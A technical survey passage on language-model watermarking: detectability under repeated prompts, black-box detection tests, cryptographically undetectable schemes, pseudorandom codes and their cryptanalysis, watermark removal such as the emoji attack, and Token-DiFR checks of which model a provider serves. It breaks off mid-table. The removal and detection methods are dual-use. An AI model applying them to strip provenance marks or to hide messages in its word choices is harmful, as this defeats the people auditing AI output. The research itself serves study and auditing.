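A stricter vLLM setting also leaves out contexts that appear in the prompt, which brought the short answers back to normal. But when the model had to reason before filling in a template, 91% of the questions still got ten identical responses, compared with almost none without the watermark. The template puts the same few tokens before every answer, so responses that diverged earlier end up in the same context.

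How much a collision distorts the output depends on the sampling rule. With Gumbel-max or inverse transform sampling, the key determines the token, and Wu, Chen and colleagues show that the total variation distance from the original distribution is 1 − Σ P(w)² on average, which is 0.42 for A and B. A milder rule, γ-reweight, shuffles the tokens along the line from 0 to 1, discards the first half of the line and doubles the rest. If A comes first, its probability drops from 0.7 to 0.4, and if B comes first, A's probability rises to 1. A's average probability is still 0.7, but the distance is only 0.3 in either order because the sampler keeps some true randomness.

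### Why a fixed key must leave a trace

Could a cleverer sampling rule avoid the problem altogether? Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, prove that it could not, under three premises:

1. The operator fixes the key k, and every response to a given prompt is an independent draw from P_k.
2. The watermark is unbiased for one response, so P_k averages to P over all keys.
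3. The watermark is detectable. For at least some keys, a test can tell draws from P_k and draws from P apart better than chance.

If P_k equaled P for almost every key, responses would have the same distribution whichever key was in use, so they would carry no information about the key. The detector could not then tell marked text from unmarked text, which contradicts the third premise. So P_k must differ from P for some share of the keys.

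The proof then shows that the difference accumulates over repeated responses. It uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, BC = Σ √(P(x) P_k(x)), which is 1 for identical distributions and smaller for all others. For m independent responses, the coefficient is BC^m, and the total variation distance is at least 1 − BC^m. If γ-reweight lowers A's probability from 0.7 to 0.4 under a particular key, the coefficient is 0.953 for one response and 0.008 for a hundred, so the distance for a hundred responses is at least 0.99.

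The argument doesn't use the second premise, so it applies to biased watermarks as well. It does need the first, because a sampler that remembers which contexts it has already used does not draw its responses independently and can keep the joint distribution of many responses exactly right. The theorem also concerns statistical distance and puts no limit on the observer's computing power. Cryptographic watermarks remain undetected over many queries because an efficient observer would take too long to find the difference. The theorem also doesn't provide a way for an outsider to find the difference without the unmarked model for comparison.

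### What repeated prompts do to eight watermarks

Wu, Cui and colleagues also built a benchmark, UWBench, to measure the drift. In one experiment they took one response from a model to each of 1,000 prompts, and in another they took 1,000 responses to each of ten prompts under a fixed key. For each of the ten prompts, they calculated the absolute difference between the average scores of the marked and unmarked responses, then averaged these differences. They scored news summaries by perplexity and translations from Romanian by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

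The table includes DiPmark, which generalises γ-reweight, and two other unbiased schemes, STA-1 and MCmark. The detection rates come from a separate test on texts of about 500 tokens, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Watermark | Perplexity, one response per prompt | Perplexity gap, repeated prompts | BLEU gap, repeated prompts | Texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.39 | 0.18 | 0.12 | – |
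| STA-1 | 6.25 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 74% |
| DiPmark (α = 0.3) | 6.41 | 0.05 | 1.23 | 69% |
| MCmark (n = 10) | 6.39 | 0.25 | 1.58 | 97% |
| γ-reweight | 6.49 | 0.16 | 1.90 | 76% |
| SynthID-Text (20 rounds) | 6.37 | 0.83 | 2.53 | 97% |
| Gumbel-max, secret list | 6.19 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 72% |
| Inverse transform, secret list | 6.58 | 1.49 | 5.07 | 48% |
| Red-green (δ = 2) | 8.37 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 97% |

With one response per prompt, text from the unbiased schemes has a perplexity close to that of unmarked text, and only the red-green watermark differs noticeably. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) similarly reports that, on two newer models and 500 open-ended questions, SynthID-Text affected the prose no more than changing the sampling seed did.

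With repeated prompts, two runs of the unmarked model differ by 0.18 in perplexity, so the small perplexity gaps of STA-1, DiPmark and γ-reweight are probably noise. In translation, however, every watermark drifts much further than the unmarked model does, and SynthID-Text drifts further than the red-green watermark, which changes the probabilities by design.

The theorem requires some drift but does not determine how much. MCmark drifted less than SynthID-Text and was just as easy to detect. Inverse transform sampling drifted most in translation and was the hardest to detect. The test used only ten prompts, so the exact order of the schemes is not very reliable.

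### Tests that need only prompts and responses

An outsider has no unmarked copy of a commercial model to compare against, so they have to look for patterns that only a watermark would produce. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for each of three common watermark designs.

The simplest case is a watermark that takes its random numbers from a secret list of length K and starts each response at a random place in the list, like that of Kuditipudi and colleagues. The same prompt and the same starting place always give the same response, so the model has at most K responses to any prompt. The probability that n queries all miss a given starting place is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. If every starting place gives a different response, the expected number of distinct responses is therefore

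K (1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ).

With K = n = 256, this is 256 × (1 − 0.367), or about 162. An unmarked model would give 256 distinct responses, provided they are long enough to make chance repeats negligible.

Gloaguen and colleagues used the prompt "This is the story of", collected 1,000 responses of 50 tokens each, and compared the growth in distinct responses with that of a model that never repeats itself. A list of 2,048 entries should yield about 791 distinct responses among the 1,000. The test detected lists of 256 and 2,048 entries in every run on seven open models. They could also estimate the list's length from the same responses, usually to within a few per cent.

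For watermarks that compute their random numbers from the preceding tokens, the test checks whether the model's word choices depend on those tokens. The prompt asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. Changing the digit gives the sampler new random numbers, but changing the verb does not, as long as the digits fill the whole context the watermark uses. The testers combined ten verbs with nine digits and took 100 responses for each combination, 9,000 in all. A watermark makes a particular fruit more or less likely after the same digits, whatever the verb.

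They designed this test for red-green watermarks. But an unbiased watermark with a fixed key also favours certain tokens in each context, and the test detected SynthID-Text on the open model Gemma-7B with a median p-value that rounds to zero. They had to match the number of digits to the watermark's context length, which they could estimate with further queries.

Some schemes also apply SynthID-Text's rule across responses. A cache records the contexts already used, and the sampler marks a token only when its context is new. The operator has to clear the cache from time to time, or less and less text would carry the watermark. The first answer in a context follows P_k and later ones follow P, so an outsider who can obtain both kinds can compare them for evidence of the watermark. In the two-word example, a key that selects A would always give A as the first answer after the cache is cleared,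 but only 70% of the time from then until the next clearing.

Gloaguen and colleagues have the model repeat a random string before choosing between two fruits, to make sure nobody else has used the context. They compare 75 choices made with the context in the cache with 75 made after clearing the cache. An outsider could get a fresh cache by waiting or switching accounts. In their simulations, the test detected a cached version of inverse transform sampling in every run at the 5% significance level, and γ-reweight and DiPmark in 56–100% of runs, depending on the model. At late-2024 prices, each of the three tests would have cost less than $3 to run on GPT-4o.

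### From the 2024 nulls to the 2026 audit of Claude

In 2024 Gloaguen and colleagues ran all three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no evidence of a watermark. They also found none in Gemini 1.5 Flash when they used it through Google's developer API, which was consistent with what Google said at the time. These results are now out of date. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a poster first said that text from the API doesn't carry the watermark, then checked with "the team" and reported that it does. Anthropic now watermarks Claude's text as well.

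Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, could therefore test a model with a publicly declared watermark. In September 2026 he applied the fruit test to Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations and never detected a watermark. He then reproduced one possible reason on an open Qwen model. The test's prompt contains the digits, so a sampler that counts contexts in the prompt as already seen leaves the watermark off where the test measures it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's sampler does this.

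In his redesigned prompt, Desyatirikov gives the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asks it to write the number without them, which creates a context that does not occur in the prompt. The probability of Fable's preferred fruit then varied by 0.57 depending on the last digit, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that carried no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. A Qwen model without a watermark also showed a range of 0.59 on the same kind of prompt, so a model's ordinary preferences can produce an effect of this size.

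The best evidence came after Anthropic extended the watermark to the two comparison models. One of them then showed a shift of the same size and pattern as Fable's, without any refusals. Such a before-and-after comparison largely makes up for not having an unmarked copy, but few outsiders will have collected data before the watermark was added.

### What the fixes cost the detector

More keys would make collisions rarer, but the detector would have to try them all. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate for one key will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of unrelated texts if it tests 100 independent keys at the same threshold. To avoid this, it must raise the threshold, which makes it miss more marked texts. Guo and colleagues calculate that keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1% with ten keys requires raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations.

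A small pool of keys doesn't hide a watermark well either. Gloaguen and colleagues still detected red-green watermarks that picked one of three keys at random for each response. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, also detected watermarks that start at a random place in a secret list. They prompt the model to begin with a few random words, and treat responses with the same opening as products of the same key. If changing the opening shifts the answers to two similar questions in the same way, they infer a watermark. They need at least 10,000 responses for these watermarks, but 1,000 are enough for watermarks that depend only on the preceding tokens.

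They also measured the drawbacks of hiding a watermark from their test. Lengthening a secret list from 420 to 2,048 entries lowered the similarity that reveals the watermark from 0.48 to 0.23, compared with 0.04 for an unmarked model. But checking a single text then took 194 seconds instead of 38. For a red-green watermark, a pool of eight keys lowered the similarity from 0.34 to 0.16 and kept checking fast. But on texts that another model had rewritten, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms, fell from 0.84 to 0.70.

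Another approach adds true randomness to each response. Wu, Chen and colleagues modified γ-reweight to keep part of the first half of the line instead of discarding all of it. With their strongest setting, repeated prompts shifted the average perplexity barely more than in an unmarked model. But the share of marked texts detected, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, fell from 95% to 41%.

A little randomness can sometimes make a watermark much harder to detect. When Gloaguen and colleagues let the sampler ignore the secret list at a random 5% of tokens, their test could no longer detect a list of 2,048 entries with 1,000 queries. The test counts exact duplicates, and one freely chosen word can turn a duplicate into a new response. A list of 256 entries remained easy to detect. vLLM also offers an option that switches at random between two keys from token to token. Guo and colleagues calculate that,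 at the default setting, this preserves 82% of the extra agreement between answers that a single key produces.

An operator can also make the responses to one request exactly independent by giving each its own key or by keeping one record of used contexts for all of them. Guo and colleagues tested both methods on school maths problems, with ten answers per request. The detector caught 52% of the marked answers with a single fixed key, 33% with ten separate keys and 29% with a shared record. The shared record did worst because the answers had so many phrases in common that only 53% of the tokens could carry the mark.

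Their own method, SOLO, computes the random numbers from the last two tokens and two it selects from earlier in the text. Parallel answers share such contexts less often, so 68% of the tokens were watermarked and the detector identified 37% of the answers. The guarantee covers only the responses to one request. If someone sends the same prompt in separate requests, the same key will still be used in the same contexts.

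All the tests depend on making the sampler reuse a context, which is easy when the preceding words are predictable. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore tried a Gumbel-max watermark that switches on only when the preceding tokens were sufficiently improbable, an idea from Christ and colleagues. Raising the required improbability weakened both the outsider's secret-list test and the key holder's detector, but the outsider's test lost power faster.

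## Watermarks that no efficient observer can detect without the key

An observer can detect an unbiased watermark by repeating prompts if the sampler reuses the same keyed numbers whenever a short context recurs. Christ and colleagues prevent this by starting to mark a response only once it contains so much randomness that its opening will practically never recur. An observer can then send any prompts, as often as they like, and would still need an infeasible amount of computing to detect the watermark.

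### Undetectability, soundness and completeness

The first of the three properties they define is undetectability, which means that no efficient distinguisher can tell the watermarked sampler from the ordinary one with more than a negligible advantage, even with adaptive queries and access to the model's true next-token probabilities.

Soundness protects people from false accusations. It requires that, for any fixed text of reasonable length chosen independently of the key, the probability over random keys that the detector flags it is negligible.

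Completeness means that the detector finds the watermark whenever a response contains enough randomness. Christ and colleagues measure this randomness by the empirical entropy,

H(x) = −log₂ P(x),

where P(x) is the model's probability of giving the response x. It is the number of random bits that went into drawing this particular response. In the two-word example, each A adds 0.51 bits and each B adds 1.74. A response that the model gives with certainty has none. A scheme is complete with threshold b if the detector has only a negligible chance of missing a response with at least b bits, where b may grow with the length of the response.

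The idea of undetectability comes from steganography, the study of hiding messages in ordinary-looking ones. A steganographic scheme is secure if an eavesdropper can't tell whether a text contains a hidden message, even when the eavesdropper chose that message. Earlier schemes don't carry over directly to watermarking language models, because their encoders can only draw samples of ordinary text and don't know how predictable it is. These schemes either assume that the text has enough entropy or lose their security when it doesn't. The operator of a language model can see the probability of every possible next token, and so can leave predictable passages unmarked.

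### Why a key and entropy are necessary

Without a secret key, undetectability and completeness would contradict each other, because any observer could run the detector on a few responses. An operator can still publish the key, which lets everyone detect the watermark, but the text remains as good as before by any efficient measure of quality that doesn't use the key.

Entropy is necessary because an observer can count common responses. Under any one key, the watermarked sampler has to favour responses that the detector flags, and soundness means the ordinary sampler rarely produces those. If such a response has 10 bits of empirical entropy, its original probability is 1/1,024, and an observer who sends the same prompt a few hundred thousand times can measure any noticeable change in its frequency. Christ and colleagues prove more generally that if a scheme marks a non-negligible share of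 the responses with at most h bits, an observer can detect the watermark with queries and computing time exponential in h.

The average entropy of a model's responses does not show whether a given response can be watermarked. Suppose a model stops immediately 99% of the time and otherwise writes 10,000 random bits. Its average entropy exceeds 100 bits, but no sound and undetectable scheme can mark more than about 1% of its responses.

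### Using the opening of a response as its serial number

A simple undetectable scheme draws complete responses until it finds one, x, for which all b bits of F_k(x) are zero, where F_k is a pseudorandom function. The detector computes F_k(x) and checks for the zeros. An observer notices nothing, because F_k(x) behaves like b new coin flips for every new response. To avoid repetitions, the scheme does not mark responses with at most 6n bits of empirical entropy, where n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key. But unrelated texts pass the check with probability 2^(−b), and each answer takes about 2^b draws. A false-alarm rate of one in a million would therefore require drawing about a million responses per answer.

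The main construction marks one choice at a time, as in the two-word example. There the operator set u_j = F_k(j), so a second response reused the same numbers. A unique serial number r for each response would prevent this, because the sampler could set u_j = F_k(r, j). But the detector also needs r. With a simple counter it would have to try every number ever issued, and the operator can't print the number in the text without changing the output. Christ and colleagues therefore use the opening of the response itself:

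1. The sampler makes its first choices with true randomness and adds up their empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches n bits, it stores everything written so far as r.
3. For every later binary choice j, it computes u_j = F_k(r, j) and uses it to pick a 1 or a 0 by the same rule as before.

The detector isn't given the point where the opening ends, so it tries every possible one. For each, it computes the keyed numbers and scores the rest of the text with the same logarithmic rule as in the two-word example. Unrelated text scores ℓ on average, where ℓ is the number of binary digits scored. The detector flags the text if the score for any opening exceeds ℓ by more than n√ℓ.

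Two responses share keyed numbers only if they share an opening. Since every stored opening has at least n bits of empirical entropy, a new response repeats a particular earlier opening with probability at most 2^(−n). With n = 128 and a billion responses, the chance of any repetition is below 10^(−20). Apart from this small chance, the two-step argument from the two-word example applies to all the responses together.

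The formal guarantee requires a lot of text. The unmarked news summaries in the UWBench tests had a perplexity of about 6.4, or roughly 2.7 bits per token, so the sampler needs about 48 tokens to collect 128 bits. With 17 binary digits per token and n = 128, the marked part that follows has to be about 81,000 tokens long for its average score to reach the threshold, because n√ℓ amounts to 128 standard deviations. An operator who settled for six standard deviations, still a very strict test, would need only about 180 marked tokens.

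A second version works on excerpts. Once a block of text contains enough entropy, it becomes the serial number for the next block. The detector has to try every possible start and end of a block, so the number of combinations grows with the cube of the text's length.

### Why this is compatible with the theorem on repeated queries

The theorem on repeated queries still applies to this scheme because it puts no limit on the observer's computing power, so the statistical difference accumulates under a fixed key. Christ and colleagues describe a test that detects any sound watermark with a key of K bits. If the detector flags a watermarked response with probability ε, the observer collects 10K/ε² responses from the watermarked sampler and as many from the ordinary one. The observer then runs the detector with every possible key, looking for one that flags many more responses in the first collection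 than in the second.

If K is 128 and ε is close to 1, about 1,280 responses of each kind are enough. But trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at 10¹⁸ per second would take about ten trillion years, so no efficient observer can run this test.

If the operator could use a truly random function instead of F_k, an observer would have no short key to search for. The statistical difference would stay tiny until openings began to repeat, which could take around 2⁶⁴ responses for n = 128.

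### Codes that look random but survive editing

The detector in this scheme needs an exact copy of the opening. If someone changes each token with probability 5%, a 48-token opening survives intact only about 9% of the time. The version for excerpts has the same weakness in every block.

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) solves this problem with a new kind of code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message, producing a codeword from which the receiver can recover the message even if the codeword is damaged. In a pseudorandom code, codewords must also look like random bits to any efficient observer without the decoding key, however many the observer sees. These requirements are hard to reconcile because redundancy creates patterns that could distinguish codewords from random bits.

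To watermark a response, the sampler generates a new codeword and uses one of its bits for each binary choice. Let p be the model's probability of a 1.

- If p is at most ½, the sampler outputs a 1 with probability 2p when the code bit is 1, and never when it is 0.
- If p is above ½, it always outputs a 1 when the code bit is 1, and does so with probability 2p − 1 when it is 0.

If word A stands for 1 and has probability 0.7, the sampler always picks A when the code bit is 1 and picks it 40% of the time when the bit is 0. On average, it still picks A 70% of the time.

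The text is then a damaged copy of the codeword. In this example, 80% of the words match their code bits. In general the error rate is |p − ½|, so a choice that is certain under the model matches only half the time and carries no information about the codeword. The detector converts the text to a string of bits and runs the decoder on it, without needing the prompt or an intact opening.

A pseudorandom function gives a simple code of this kind. The encoder picks the first m bits at random and uses the function to compute each later bit from the m bits before it. The decoder counts how many bits fit this rule. A single wrong bit can spoil the check at its own position and at the next m, so the code only tolerates error rates well below 1/m. A smaller m allows a higher error rate, but the same m bits begin to repeat after fewer codewords, roughly 2^(m/2). With m = 20, the error rate has to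 stay well below 5%, and repetitions appear after about a thousand codewords. Christ and Gunn point out that earlier watermarks based on preceding tokens, including the one by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, implicitly use such a code.

### Hidden parity checks

Their main construction avoids this trade-off with parity checks. A parity check is a set of positions in which the number of 1s has to be even. The secret key is a long list of checks, each covering t randomly chosen positions out of N. The encoder picks a random string that satisfies all the checks and then flips a small share of its bits. The decoder counts how many checks a string satisfies. An unrelated string satisfies about half. If a share q of a codeword's bits is wrong, each check still holds with probability

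½ + ½(1 − 2q)^t.

| Wrong bits | Checks satisfied, t = 3 | t = 7 | t = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 60.5% | 52.2% |
| 20% | 60.8% | 51.4% | 50.04% |
| 30% | 53.2% | 50.08% | 50.0001% |

Checks that cover few positions tolerate more damage but are easier to find. If each check covers t = 3 positions and N = 18,432, there are about a trillion possible checks, and an observer can test each one on a collection of codewords. Christ and Gunn therefore make t proportional to log N. The number of possible checks then grows faster than any fixed power of N, while the code still tolerates a constant error rate.

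The security argument uses matrices of bits. The checks form the rows of a matrix P, and the encoder has a second matrix G for which PG = 0. A codeword is

x = Gs ⊕ e,

where s is a new random string, e is the noise, and ⊕ adds bits without carrying. Since PG = 0, multiplying by P leaves only Pe, which consists mostly of zeros when the noise and the checks are sparse enough.

The claim that codewords look random rests on the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption. For a random G, LPN holds that no efficient algorithm can tell Gs ⊕ e from random bits, even when given G. Without the noise e, linear algebra would be enough to tell them apart. But the G in this code is not fully random, since it has to satisfy the hidden checks. Christ and Gunn address this with either of two assumptions. The first is that LPN resists even algorithms whose running time is exponential in the square root of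 the problem's size. The second requires LPN to resist only efficient algorithms, but adds the planted XOR assumption, under which no efficient algorithm can detect a sparse check hidden in an otherwise random G. In August 2026, *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* still named the stronger form of LPN as the basis for such codes.

LPN holds even for an observer who knows G, so the operator can publish G. Anyone can then use G to watermark text, but only someone with P can detect the mark.

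The resulting watermark survives random changes to any constant fraction, below one half, of the bits. If the text has few repeated words, it also survives random deletion of any constant fraction of the bits. In both cases, what remains must have enough entropy. An anonymous reviewer told Christ and Gunn that the planted XOR assumption was false for the setting they had chosen in an earlier version of the paper, and they changed the setting without losing any results. They also found a gap in the robustness proof for responses with several codewords, where damage to one could depend on the others. They fixed the proof by masking each codeword with a random string.

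### The cryptanalysis of December 2025

The security proofs hold for sufficiently long codes, but Christ and Gunn did not specify how long. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculated how many operations known techniques would need to attack codes of realistic length. The paper assumed 4,096 tokens of 32 bits each, or N = 2¹⁷, and an attacker who has the published matrix G. The table shows the number of operations as a power of 2, next to the security level that the paper understood to be claimed for the code.

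| Positions per check (t) | Promised security | Detection by recovering part of the key | Detection through weak keys | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 21 | 23 | 72 |
| 4 | 63 | 29 | 23 | 73 |
| 7 | 107 | 52 | 43 | 74 |
| 10 | 148 | 73 | 66 | 74 |
| 14 | 202 | 100 | 94 | 73 |

At t = 3, detection takes about 2²² (four million) operations, which any laptop can do in a moment. At t = 14, detection is impractical because it would take a million processors, each doing a billion operations per second, about four months. The removal attack, however, needs hardly any more computation at t = 14 than at t = 3. The weak-key figures are averages over many keys, most of which are safe when t is large.

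If only the operator applies the watermark, they do not need to publish G, and keeping it secret would block these attacks as described. The sparsest codes would still be vulnerable, because an observer could search through all possible checks using only the outputs.

Cryptographers usually aim for 128-bit security, which means the best attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. Wang and colleagues calculate that the removal attack makes this level of security impossible unless N exceeds 2²⁴, which at 17 bits per token is about a million tokens in a single response.

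Low entropy is a more immediate problem. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with responses of 1,024 tokens and 18 bits per token, even the key holder could not detect the watermark at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.4, the detector found it in 60% of responses, but the text often mixed languages and was hard to read. At 1.6 and above, detection improved further, but the text was almost unreadable.

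The decoding rule explains this result. With t = 3 and the 17,510 checks used, the decoder accepts at most about 22% wrong bits. The encoder deliberately adds 10%, so sampling can add only about 15%. If every binary choice were either certain or a fair coin flip, at most 30% could be certain, and each token would need 12 to 13 bits of entropy, whereas the UWBench summaries had about 2.7 bits per token.

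Their experiment writes every token in binary, which produces many predictable bits. Christ and Gunn also allow an encoding that assigns each token a single random bit. This wastes less of the code on predictable bits, but makes the code 18 times shorter for the same text.

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) defines pseudorandom codes over a general vocabulary, so a code symbol could stand for a whole token. Christ and colleagues showed that an undetectable watermark must leave low-entropy responses unmarked, and this limit applies whatever code is used.

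Image generators have much more entropy because they start from a large array of random numbers. A related watermark sets the signs of these numbers with a pseudorandom code. Wang and colleagues could detect it in 93% of cases at t = 3 by recovering part of the key. They also removed it from 67 of 100 images while changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, and from 96 with changes of up to 16 steps.

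### Repairs and alternative codes

Wang and colleagues propose generating keys by picking the secret checks first and then deriving G from them. This makes weak keys extremely rare, but the time to generate a key grows with the cube of N instead of its square. To prevent key recovery, they recommend longer codes and larger values of t, such as N = 2²⁰ with t = 15. But the code then tolerates fewer errors, which makes it even less suitable for predictable text. They found no practical settings that would also give 128-bit security against removal. For images, they suggest adding more noise to the codewords.

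They also note, citing *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025), that all existing pseudorandom codes are vulnerable to attacks in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The cited paper bases new codes on a different problem. Garg, Gunn and Wang have studied codes that need only one-way functions, but the error rate they tolerate shrinks as the code gets longer. Ghentiyala and Guruswami have studied codes that need no unproven assumption if the observer has limited memory.

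### Watermarks that anyone can check

A publicly detectable watermark lets people verify a text without asking the model's operator. Publishing the secret key of the original scheme would achieve this, but anyone could then forge the watermark by running the same sampler on another model, making its text appear to come from the operator. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because it covers only texts that don't depend on the key.

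Digital signatures avoid the problem, since only the operator can produce them but anyone can check them. According to *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026), only a few undetectable schemes also prevent forgery, and they do it by hiding signatures in the text. Anyone who runs the public check can recognise the watermark, but to everyone else the text looks the same as unmarked text.

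Unforgeability conflicts with robustness. A detector that tolerates edits will still flag a response after someone inserts "not" into its most important sentence, even though the model didn't write the altered sentence. Christ and Gunn therefore provide two detectors. The robust detector uses the secret key and recognises edited text. The public detector identifies which portion of a text the model produced, and no efficient user can make it attribute to the model text that the model did not write.

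### No undetectable watermark is impossible to remove

Christ and colleagues prove that a user can obtain unmarked text from any model with an undetectable watermark if the user can supply the beginning of a response and have the model continue it, which is a fairly strong form of access. The user asks for one token, appends it to the text so far, and asks again, so the number of queries is proportional to the length of the text. In Christ and colleagues' own scheme, the sampler starts every response with true randomness, so none of these tokens carries the watermark.

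Other undetectable schemes can't prevent this either. An efficient observer can measure how often each token comes first by repeating the query, so under nearly every key those frequencies have to stay very close to the original model's. A text assembled from first tokens therefore contains almost no information about the key, and soundness implies the detector will not flag it. A service can block this method by not letting users supply the beginning of a response, although a user may be able to approximate it with a prompt.

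Simpler attacks need no special access. In the "emoji attack", a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word, then deletes the emojis. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats their watermark, because it breaks up every passage that the detector needs intact. Pseudorandom codes tolerate random deletions, but Christ and Gunn's proof covers only a constant rate of deletions and sufficiently varied text.

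*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* aims for a detector that still works after someone who knows the secret key makes a small number of edits. This is compatible with the removal theorem, which is about assembling a new text rather than lightly editing a marked one. Christ and Gunn also discuss a broader argument by Zhang and colleagues that producing a random response is easier for someone who already has one response to work from. A random response can't carry the watermark, because the detector would otherwise raise many false alarms. Any watermarked model therefore helps its users, to some extent, produce unmarked text.

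## Checking which model is being served by fixing the random seed

An unbiased watermark stays hidden because outsiders don't know where the sampler's random numbers come from. An auditor who knows those numbers can use the same arithmetic to check which model produced a text.

Many companies sell access to models that others trained, such as Meta's Llama models, and the customer sees only the responses. A provider can save money by serving a smaller model under the advertised name, or by quantizing the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) also gives less dishonest reasons for a switch, such as moving requests to another version when the advertised one is overloaded. Bugs can have similar effects. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes one at Anthropic that for weeks kept the sampler from choosing the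 most likely tokens, so some responses to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

Undisclosed changes seem to be common. In summer 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 endpoints, each one provider's version of one Llama model. Eleven produced text with a different distribution from text generated with Meta's published weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven providers.

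### Comparing samples

Gao and colleagues collect completions from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model. They measure the similarity of two completions by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If the models are identical, a served completion resembles a reference completion as much as it resembles another served one. Their test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy,

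M = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

where k is the count, x and x′ are completions from the reference model, and y and y′ come from the endpoint. With 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt, the test detected quantized or watermarked models in a median of 77% of trials, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

M is proportional to the square of the change in the model's probabilities. If a model gives word A a probability of 0.72 instead of 0.70, M for a single word is only 0.0008. A provider can exploit this by mixing models. If it sends a fifth of its requests to a cheaper version, M is 1/25 of what it would be if every request went there. When Cai and colleagues mixed in an 8-bit version of a large Llama model, the test did no better than chance.

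A dishonest provider could also recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore use ordinary user prompts and send each one only once. The reference model answers the same prompt 100 times, and they score every answer by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens. If the two models are the same, the served answer's score is equally likely to have any rank among the scores. The detection rate, averaged over cases where a substitute model answered anywhere from 0 to 100% of prompts, was 39–64% for 4-bit versions of three models. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

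All such tests can detect only a change in the output distribution. A provider that ran the right model but chose words to carry a hidden message would pass if the distribution stayed the same.

### What a shared seed adds

In the two-word example, an auditor who only counts answers needs about 8,400 of them to tell that A's probability is 0.72 and not 0.70, with an error rate of roughly 2%. An auditor who knows the random number u behind each choice can look for words on which the two models disagree. They disagree whenever u falls between 0.70 and 0.72, which happens for 2% of words. After 200 words, the probability of at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%.

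The gain is larger for smaller changes. The number of words needed grows with 1/TV² for counting, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' distributions, and with 1/TV for recomputing. This also holds for other sampling rules, because two models that share their random numbers must choose different words with probability at least TV.

However, an honest provider's tokens don't always match either. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and gave 80 different answers. A verifier therefore has to tell mismatches caused by rounding from those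 caused by a different model.

### Token-DiFR step by step

Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, short for Token-Divergence-From-Reference, for this purpose. It applies to Gumbel-max sampling, which vLLM and most other modern inference programs use even when they add no watermark. The verifier needs the prompt, the response, the seed and a trusted copy of the model, and proceeds as follows:

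1. It feeds the prompt and the whole response through the reference model in one pass. This gives the raw score ℓ_i (the logit) of every possible token i at every position, and it is several times faster than writing the response. Since the model always sees the provider's own preceding tokens, an early mismatch does not throw off the later comparisons.
2. It regenerates the Gumbel noise g_i from the seed and computes z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i, where T is the temperature. Its own choice, t̂, is the token with the largest z.
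3. It compares this choice with the token t* that the provider claims to have sampled. The score for that position is the gap δ = z(t̂) − z(t*), which is zero if the tokens are the same.
4. It caps very large gaps, so that a few outliers can't dominate, and averages the scores over many tokens.
5. It flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold, which it sets by scoring honest runs on trusted machines.

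The size of the gap shows whether rounding could plausibly explain a mismatch. In the earlier Gumbel-max example, A has probability 0.7 and the number 0.5, while B has probability 0.3 and the number 0.6, so the verifier chooses A. If the provider returns B, the gap is 0.54. For rounding to explain this, the provider's machine must have computed A's probability as less than about 0.58. In honest runs of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, only about one token in a thousand had a gap above 0.2. When the same model had 4-bit weights, one token in a hundred had a gap above 1.36.

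### How many tokens the check needs

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, with 2,000 chat prompts and up to 512 tokens per response. Correctly configured runs used two types of GPU and several ways of dividing the work among GPUs. In other runs, the researchers introduced one fault at a time: the wrong seed, 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache (the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens) or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

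The table gives the results for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which was the hardest to check. The numbers measure how well the average score separates faulty runs from honest ones, counting only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. A value of 0.5 means the score does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
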